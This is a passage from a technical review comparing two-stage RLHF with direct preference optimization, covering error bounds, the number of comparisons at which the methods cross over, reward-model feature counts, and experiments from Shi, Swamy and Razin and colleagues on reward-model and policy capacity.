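G(π_θ̃) ≤ D(π_θ̃) + Θ( Λ_P d_P/(βn) ) + min{ 2ε_app, O( β KL(π_θ* ‖ π_β) ) }.

Here π_θ* is the best log-linear fit to the regularized optimum π_β. The last term is proportional to β, so a developer can make it vanish by lowering β as n grows, provided the divergence stays bounded. With β of order √(d_P/n), the regularization bias, the estimation error and this term all have that order. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO, unlike two-stage RLHF, can avoid the error caused by a misspecified reward.

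The conclusion depends on the policy class. The paper's section on this case begins by assuming that π_β is log-linear, which makes the divergence zero, so DPO has no extra error at any temperature. The proof drops this assumption, but the divergence can then grow without bound as β falls. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, if the policy features can't tell the two responses apart either and μ gives each probability 1/2, every log-linear policy gives them equal probability, while π_β moves toward the better one as β falls. The term β KL(π_θ* ‖ π_β) is 0.001 at β = 1, 0.012 at β = 0.1 and 0.043 at β = 0.01, and it approaches 0.05 as β goes to zero. The constant hidden in the O-notation is also very large, because it contains the number of possible responses.

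So DPO avoids the constant only if the policy class contains the optimal policy. When the policy chooses a whole response at once and μ is log-linear, this means that the true reward is a weighted sum of policy features, apart from any part that depends only on the prompt. A reward model built on the same features would have no approximation error either. In that setting, the error comes from choosing too few reward features, and a developer can avoid it without giving up the reward model.

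### The crossover

Suppose that the policy class does contain the optimum. With constants, logarithms and coverage set aside, two-stage RLHF has the smaller bound while

√(d_R/n) + 2ε_app < √(d_P/n).

Multiplying by √n and rearranging gives

n < ( (√d_P − √d_R) / (2ε_app) )².

In the running example, (√1,000 − √10)² is 1,010 − 200 = 810, and dividing by (2 × 0.05)² = 0.01 gives 81,000 comparisons.

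| Comparisons, n | Two-stage RLHF, √(d_R/n) + 0.1 | DPO, √(d_P/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.132 | 0.316 |
| 81,000 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.103 | 0.032 |

At 10,000 comparisons, the ten-feature model would still have the smaller bound with an ε_app of up to 0.14. Beyond the crossover, more comparisons hardly help that model, since going from 81,000 to a million lowers its bound by less than 0.01.

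These are the unregularized rates, which suit a developer who takes β toward zero. At a fixed temperature the reward model's mistakes matter less, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow them. The earlier formula for the regularized gap was an integral of the variance of the reward error, divided by β. An error that stays within ±ε_app has a variance of at most ε_app², so after the integration it contributes at most

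ε_app² / (2β).

At β = 0.1 this is 0.0125, compared with 2ε_app = 0.1. Under the assumptions behind the d/(βn) rates (preferences close to even, and features and errors that vary about as much under the trained policy as in the data), two-stage RLHF has the smaller bound while

d_R/(βn) + ε_app²/(2β) < d_P/(βn), or n < 2(d_P − d_R)/ε_app².

The temperature cancels. In the running example the crossover moves from 81,000 to 792,000 comparisons.

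| ε_app | Crossover, unregularized | Crossover, regularized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,025,000 | 19,800,000 |
| 0.05 | 81,000 | 792,000 |
| 0.1 | 20,250 | 198,000 |

The values in both columns grow as 1/ε_app², so halving the approximation error without adding features quadruples the number of comparisons DPO needs to catch up.

### Choosing the number of reward features

A developer can also add features, which lowers ε_app and raises the estimation error. The best number of features depends on how quickly ε_app falls. Suppose the developer adds features in order of importance and ε_app = 0.5/d_R until all 1,000 are included, when it becomes zero. With ten features, ε_app is then 0.05, as before. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is as follows.

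| Reward features, d_R | Estimation, √(d_R/n) | Approximation, 2ε_app | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 34 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.316 |

Setting the derivative of √(d_R/n) + 1/d_R to zero gives d_R = (4n)^(1/3), which is 34 for 10,000 comparisons and 159 for a million. The best size for the reward model therefore grows with the data, but much more slowly. A reward model of this size has a smaller bound than DPO both at 10,000 comparisons (0.088 against 0.316) and at a million (0.019 against 0.032). The ten-feature model has a larger bound than DPO at a million comparisons.

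For reward models that are neural networks, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar decomposition. The shortfall in the likelihood is at most twice a stochastic error, which grows with the size of the network, plus an approximation error, which shrinks with it. When the depth grows as √n, the two balance, and the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward has an error of order

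n^( −s / ((j + 2s)(3 − 2a)) ).

Here j is the number of inputs to the reward function and s measures its smoothness, roughly how many derivatives it has. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best response to the alternatives. With j = 10, s = 1 and very clear preferences (a close to 1), the exponent is about −1/12, so halving the error takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons, while a linear model needs four times as many. The rate is this slow because it assumes almost nothing about the form of the reward. This suggests that when labels are scarce, it is worth accepting some approximation error to use fixed features.

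In practice nobody knows ε_app, and the obvious way to choose a reward model's size is to test how well it predicts held-out comparisons. This test measures the average error over the pairs people compared. Liu and colleagues point out that once a policy optimizes the fitted reward, the loss depends instead on the error at the responses the policy chooses. In the example with responses A, B and C, the fitted reward predicts every held-out comparison of A and B as well as any model could, and the policy still loses 0.5. Liu and colleagues list the question of when optimizing an imperfect reward is safe among the field's open problems.

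Shi and colleagues reach a related conclusion by deriving the loss a reward model should minimize if the only goal is a good final policy. When the policy class can express every reward in the reward class, that loss is the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs of responses drawn from the policy the reward model induces. Maximum likelihood instead averages over the pairs in the dataset and weights them differently. A reward model that is too small will make some errors, and maximum likelihood does not put them where they harm the final policy least.

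### Unlimited data

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods without sampling error, assuming each finds the exact optimum of its own objective on unlimited comparisons. They measure quality by the regularized value V_β under the true reward. Which method does better depends on which of the two model classes is realizable.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
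| Policy class contains π_β | Both methods find π_β (Proposition 1) | DPO finds π_β; two-stage RLHF does no better and sometimes worse (Proposition 5) |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO does no better and sometimes worse (Proposition 3) | Either can win (Propositions 8 and 9); they tie if the reward class equals the class of implicit rewards (Proposition 6) |

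Theorem 6.2 describes the case in the top right cell, but it is uncertain how often developers face that case. By the token-by-token formula, a language model's policy has to represent more than its reward model does, so if the two networks are the same size, the policy is more likely to be misspecified. The top right case becomes plausible when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

For the bottom left cell, the paper's example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each probability 1/3. The policy's features for the third response are the average of its features for the first two. The implicit rewards are therefore x, −x and 0 for some number x, up to a constant. Comparisons of the first response with the third push x up, and comparisons of the second with the third push it down equally strongly. The DPO loss is smallest at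 x = 0, so DPO returns the reference policy, with an average reward of 2/3.

The reward model in this example can score each response freely, so two-stage RLHF learns the true rewards. It then finds the best policy in the same restricted class. At β = 0.1, that policy gives one of the two good responses a probability above 99.99% and has a regularized value of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO's policy. The best unrestricted policy would reach 0.96 by splitting its probability between the two good responses, but no policy in the class can do that while avoiding the third response. DPO does worse because it chooses the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, and a policy that favors one of two equally good responses predicts them badly, even though it earns more reward.

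Collecting new labels does not necessarily help DPO. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and β = 1, Shi and colleagues show that DPO returns the reference policy even when it keeps collecting comparisons on responses sampled from its current policy (Proposition 4). Gopalan and colleagues call the original example degenerate because of its symmetry. In their own example, described earlier, with rewards 1, 2 and 0, DPO can do worse than the reference policy. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward can't do worse than the reference policy, because that policy is in the class and has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy with a higher regularized value also has a higher average reward.

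Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss. These variables let the implicit reward match the true one, but they are limited to corrections that would not change the result of two-stage RLHF at a high temperature. In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, the corrections account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. The weight is then βθ = −0.5, as in two-stage RLHF at a high temperature, provided the comparisons link all three responses. Plain DPO can give anything between −2 (if people compare only the second and third responses) and 1 (if they compare only the first and third). The auxiliary variables must also be learned from the labels, so AuxDPO loses part of the advantage of a small policy class.

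The example for the top right cell swaps the restrictions. The rewards are again 1, 1 and 0, but now the policy can be any distribution and the reward model is linear in those features, so it must score the third response as the average of the other two. As before, the comparisons conflict, because scoring one good response above the third forces the other below it. Maximum likelihood therefore gives all three responses equal scores. The second stage then has nothing to optimize and returns the reference policy, which has a value of 2/3. DPO recovers π_β, which at β = 0.1 gives the bad response a probability of about 0.00002 and has a value of 0.96.

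Here ε_app is 0.5, so Theorem 6.1 allows a loss of up to 1. The actual loss is 1/3, even as β goes to zero. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, ε_app would be 0.05 and the loss would be at most 0.033.

When the reward and policy classes are both too small, which method does better can be a matter of luck. In one example for Proposition 8, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly prefers the first good response to the second. This error happens to draw probability away from the bad response, so two-stage RLHF reaches a value of 0.729 while DPO stays at 0.667. In an example for Proposition 9, the reward class is the larger of the two and contains a function that ranks the responses correctly but at twice the true scale. The second stage moves the policy too far toward this exaggerated reward, and DPO does better by about five millionths. The propositions prove that either method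 can do better, but they don't bound the size of the gap.

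## Experiments that vary model capacity and the amount of preference data

The bounds compare d_R with d_P, but a neural network has no single number of features. Experiments on language models vary the size of the networks, the layers that training can change, the output layer or the number of comparisons. Applying the bounds to these experiments requires choosing which quantity to treat as the dimension.

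### What dimension means in a neural network

The simplest candidate for measuring dimension is the parameter count. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model family, with 6 billion parameters in the reward model and 175 billion in the policy. By this count, d_P is about 29 times d_R. But with a million comparisons, √(d/n) would be 77 for the reward model and 418 for the policy, so neither bound would guarantee anything. Reward models are also commonly at least as large as the policy now, according to Swamy and colleagues.

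The width of the last layer fits the linear theory better, as long as training doesn't change the features. A GPT-3 reward model with about 6 billion parameters computes 4,096 features for a text, and the 175-billion policy computes 12,288, so the ratio of policy to reward dimension falls to 3. But the policy's last layer has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens, it has 618 million weights, about 150,000 times as many as the reward model's last layer.

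A third measure, the effective dimension, counts only the directions in which the data vary. If s_j are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance M, it is

d_eff = Σ_j s_j / (s_j + λ).

A direction with s_j far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with s_j far below λ adds almost nothing. The sum, d_eff, can replace d_R in the proof for the reward-learning stage. With M + λI in place of M, the label-noise term has a mean of at most d_eff/(4n) instead of d_R/(4n). Suppose a model has 12,288 features, but the compared responses differ mainly in 100 directions, with a mean squared difference of 0.01 in each of those directions and 0.0000001 in each of the others. With λ = 0.00001, the effective dimension d_eff is about 221.

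The effective dimension depends on both the network and the comparisons, so the architecture alone does not determine it. It also changes when training changes the features. None of the experiments below measures it, and the closest thing to a measurement is the sparsity of the fitted reward models described earlier.

### Freezing layers

Shi and colleagues vary capacity by freezing parts of GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters in 36 blocks. They first train it on 5,000 question-and-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, to get a reference policy. They use an existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward, so they can score any policy exactly. They repeat every run with three random seeds.

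The experiments compare two-stage RLHF with online DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on responses from its current policy. In the weak-reward condition, training changes only the reward model's output head and last block, about 20 million weights. In the weak-policy condition, the first half of the policy's blocks stay fixed, which leaves about 420 million weights trainable. The strong reward model is the true reward itself, and all layers of the strong policy are trainable.

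| | Strong reward model | Weak reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong policy | Two-stage RLHF gains an advantage as the reward scale rises | Online DPO does better |
| Weak policy | Two-stage RLHF does better | Online DPO does better |

The off-diagonal results agree with the propositions for unlimited data, since each method performs worse when the class it depends on is too small. They provide little evidence about √(d_R/n) or d_P/(βn), because the design removes most of the estimation error. With a strong reward model, two-stage RLHF uses the true reward and learns nothing from labels. Online DPO receives exact preference probabilities from the true reward instead of noisy votes. Freezing layers therefore tests the effect of limiting what a model can represent, which corresponds to ε_app, but doesn't measure how many labels the model needs.

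The weak reward model may also differ from the strong one in more than capacity. It is trained on the dataset's safety comparisons, which may not match the judgments of the harmlessness model that scores the final policies. If they don't, unfreezing every layer would not remove the error.

The top left cell is a check on the others because it shows that a gap between the two methods can appear without any difference in capacity. Both classes are as large as the setup allows, so unlimited-data theory predicts a tie. But when Shi and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, two-stage RLHF gains an advantage over DPO as the multiplier grows. Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 4. They attribute the gap to the online DPO loss, which approximates the regularized objective less well when rewards are large.

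### Reward models and policies of different sizes

Swamy and colleagues vary the size of whole networks. They use Pythia, a family of open language models, and a dataset of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They use GPT-4o to judge how often a model's summary beats one written by a person.

One experiment tests reward models without training a policy against them. It uses best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The experiment combines reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion, for N up to 25 and with three seeds. For a given policy, the three reward models give nearly identical win rates. The larger policy writes better summaries.

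This is the most direct evidence that a small network can represent the reward about as well as a large one. It also counts against using network size as d_R. All three reward models learned from the same comparisons, so the bound for the largest would be 2.2 times that for the smallest if d_R were the parameter count, and 1.4 times if d_R were the last-layer width (4,096 versus 2,048). The experiment shows no such loss. Either the larger network's features are good enough to offset the extra weights, or the effective dimension hardly changes with size.

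The result for policies supports a narrower conclusion. The policies in this test had been trained only to imitate human summaries, not on comparisons, so the larger one did better because it writes better summaries. Shi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model. It supports that claim, but it does not show that the larger policy needs more human labels.

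### Simpler policies and more complicated rewards

In another set of experiments, Swamy and colleagues keep the network at 1.4 billion parameters and change the task. The baseline is DPO on the human comparisons. They then fit an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, draw 25 responses per prompt from the DPO policy, and run DPO again on the highest- and lowest-scoring response for each prompt. They call this online DPO, but it uses no new human labels. It is two-stage RLHF with the DPO loss in the second stage, and differs from the online DPO that Shi and colleagues test.

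| Task | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after the second stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, human labels | 49.7% | 59.3% | 9.6 points |
| Full summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8% | 65.2% | 8.4 points |
| Two-word summaries, GPT-4o labels | 21.9% | 23.2% | 1.3 points |

A second pass of ordinary DPO over the human comparisons reaches 52.2%, so extra training explains only a small part of the 9.6 points.

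The two-word task cuts the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. By the token-by-token formula, the policy has to learn a soft value for every unfinished text, and a very short response has few of them. Swamy and colleagues predicted that the advantage of a reward model would therefore shrink, and it did. The middle row rules out the change of labeler as the cause. But two-word responses also leave less room for any method to improve, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of a simpler policy.

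The opposite change makes the reward harder to learn. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in a generated summary, in the same order. When ROUGE-L supplies the labels, a reward model has to predict the wording of a reference summary that it never sees. A model that could do this could also write the best response by copying that wording, so the reward is about as complicated as the optimal policy. On held-out prompts, DPO scores 0.354 and the second stage scores 0.352. A second pass of DPO scores 0.358, so the first pass had not reached DPO's limit.

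Shi and colleagues cite the same result for a different claim, that online DPO cannot make up for a policy class that is too small. But the experiment does not make the policy smaller, and the same network gained 9.6 points on the ordinary task. Neither paper tests another possible explanation. The reward model may have learned little about ROUGE-L on new prompts, because the reference wording is unpredictable, which would have left the second stage with nothing useful to optimize.

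### Changing the number of comparisons

If both errors are of order √(d/n), nine times as many comparisons cut the difference between the methods to a third.

Shi and colleagues test this with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They train GPT-2 Large with DPO, whose implicit reward they then evaluate, and as an explicit reward model, with a linear head in place of the layer that predicts tokens. They do this both for preferences about which response is better overall and for preferences about which is safer. The explicit model does better than the implicit one as the number of comparisons falls. Every model reaches at least 85% accuracy on its training data, so the difference is unlikely to come from a failure to fit the labels.

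However, the experiment changes the amount of training along with the number of comparisons. With three passes over the data in batches of four, a model trains on 750 batches at 1,000 comparisons and 6,750 at 9,000. On the largest safety dataset, the reward model gets six passes. More importantly, both models start from the same 774-million-parameter network, so although the explicit form learns from fewer labels, the result doesn't show that a smaller d_R is the cause.

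In an earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues train on smaller and smaller fractions of the summarization comparisons and find that the second stage keeps a lead of 10 to 12 points over DPO. If d_R and d_P were fixed, cutting the data to a quarter should double the difference in error. Win rates need not track the suboptimality gap closely, though, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the bounds. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the lead holds because the learned reward model grows more complicated as the data increase, while staying simpler than its optimal policy. In the bounds, d_R and d_P would then both grow with n. The number of nonzero weights in the sparse reward models also rose with the number of labels.

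### Changing only the output head

The cleanest comparisons change only how a network computes the reward. An explicit reward model scores the whole response from the network's final features, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the response's tokens.

On held-out summary comparisons, where guessing gives 0.5, Swamy and colleagues report the following validation likelihoods.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
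|---|---|---|
| Implicit, with the reference policy (DPO) | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit, without the reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The explicit model outperforms DPO at both sizes, but dropping the reference policy closes 61% of the gap in the smaller model and 82% in the larger. The explicit models also used a learning rate ten times higher. The ranking is the same in best-of-N sampling when N is large.

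Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They train explicit and implicit reward models from the same six starting networks, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and loss. The data are either general chat comparisons (UltraFeedback) or comparisons of solutions to math problems (RewardMATH). They vary the head and the kind of test, but do not treat network capacity or the number of comparisons as variables.

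| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Math and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Math | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Math | Another math dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Math | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Shi and colleagues cite these results to support their claim that DPO learns rewards less efficiently. The first two rows fit the claim, but the third has a ten-point difference in the opposite direction, which a smaller d_R does not explain.

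Razin and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of cue each model uses. Suppose training changes only the last layer. One gradient step on a comparison then changes the explicit reward of a new response in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the final features of the new, preferred and rejected responses. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar features, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward too. For an implicit reward, each term in the corresponding sum has a coefficient that depends on whether the tokens match. The coefficient can be negative, in which case raising the reward of one response lowers that of a paraphrase. In a test with responses that agree or disagree with a statement, both kinds of model rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remain perfect and the implicit ones are right about 2% of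 the time.

For one-token responses, this explanation can be restated in terms of dimension. Let D be the number of final features and V the vocabulary size. With a frozen network, the policy is exactly log-linear. Its feature vector ψ(x, y) has V blocks of D entries, with the prompt's features in the block for token y and zeros everywhere else. So d_P = V·D, while the explicit model has d_R = D. For Llama-3.2-1B, d_P is about 263 million and d_R is 2,048.

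Training on a comparison changes only the blocks of the two tokens it contains. If neither of two tokens appeared in training, their implicit rewards remain tied, and the model's accuracy on them is 50% however many comparisons there are. In the bounds, the smallest eigenvalue of M_P is zero because the data don't cover those directions. Razin and colleagues prove the 50% result in their Theorem 2, which also shows that the explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the features separate good responses from bad ones.

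In the accuracy results above, by contrast, training changes the whole network. The explicit and implicit models share a backbone with billions of trainable weights and differ only at the output, so swapping the head doesn't separate the effect of d_R from that of d_P. It does show that the form of the output affects what a network learns from the same labels, which a parameter count doesn't capture.

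Razin and colleagues also dispute the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. They prove (Theorem 1) that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 requires raising this rate to no more than about 2 in 100,000, so the policy can rank responses correctly and still almost never solve the problem.

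They confirm this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a model with about a billion parameters ranks held-out pairs correctly 99.3% of the time with an implicit reward and 98.0% with an explicit one. When used to generate routes, the implicit model produces no correct ones.

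This is strong evidence against a general rule that implicit rewards are harder to learn whenever generation is harder than verification. It is weaker evidence against the dimension argument, because of how the soft value behaves in this task. If the reward is δ for a correct route and 0 for any other, the soft value formula from the two-token example applies here, with p now the probability that the reference policy completes an unfinished route correctly. When p is tiny for nearly every unfinished route, the soft value is close to zero, and the policy has little to learn until the route is almost complete. Its task is then close to the reward model's task of checking a route. In summarization, a reference policy often has a fair chance of writing a good summary, so the soft value can vary from the first token. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain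 why policies trained by DPO and two-stage RLHF differ in quality, but they object to using it to explain differences in reward accuracy.

### The missing simulation

No published simulation appears to vary d_R, d_P and n separately. Li and colleagues' second-stage simulations come closest, but they vary the number of prompts instead of the number of labels.

Such a simulation would be easy to run in the linear setting. It would generate labels from a known reward with d_R features, fit the reward model on those features and DPO on d_P features that include them, and compute the regularized gap for each. In the running example, large-sample theory predicts that raising d_R from 10 to 40 would double the reward model's typical error and leave DPO's unchanged. Runs with fewer comparisons than policy features would be more informative, because large-sample theory fails there.

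For a language model, the experimenter could freeze the network and generate labels from a reward that depends on a chosen number of its final features. That would set d_R directly, and the experimenter could then vary the number of comparisons and the trainable part of the policy without changing d_R.
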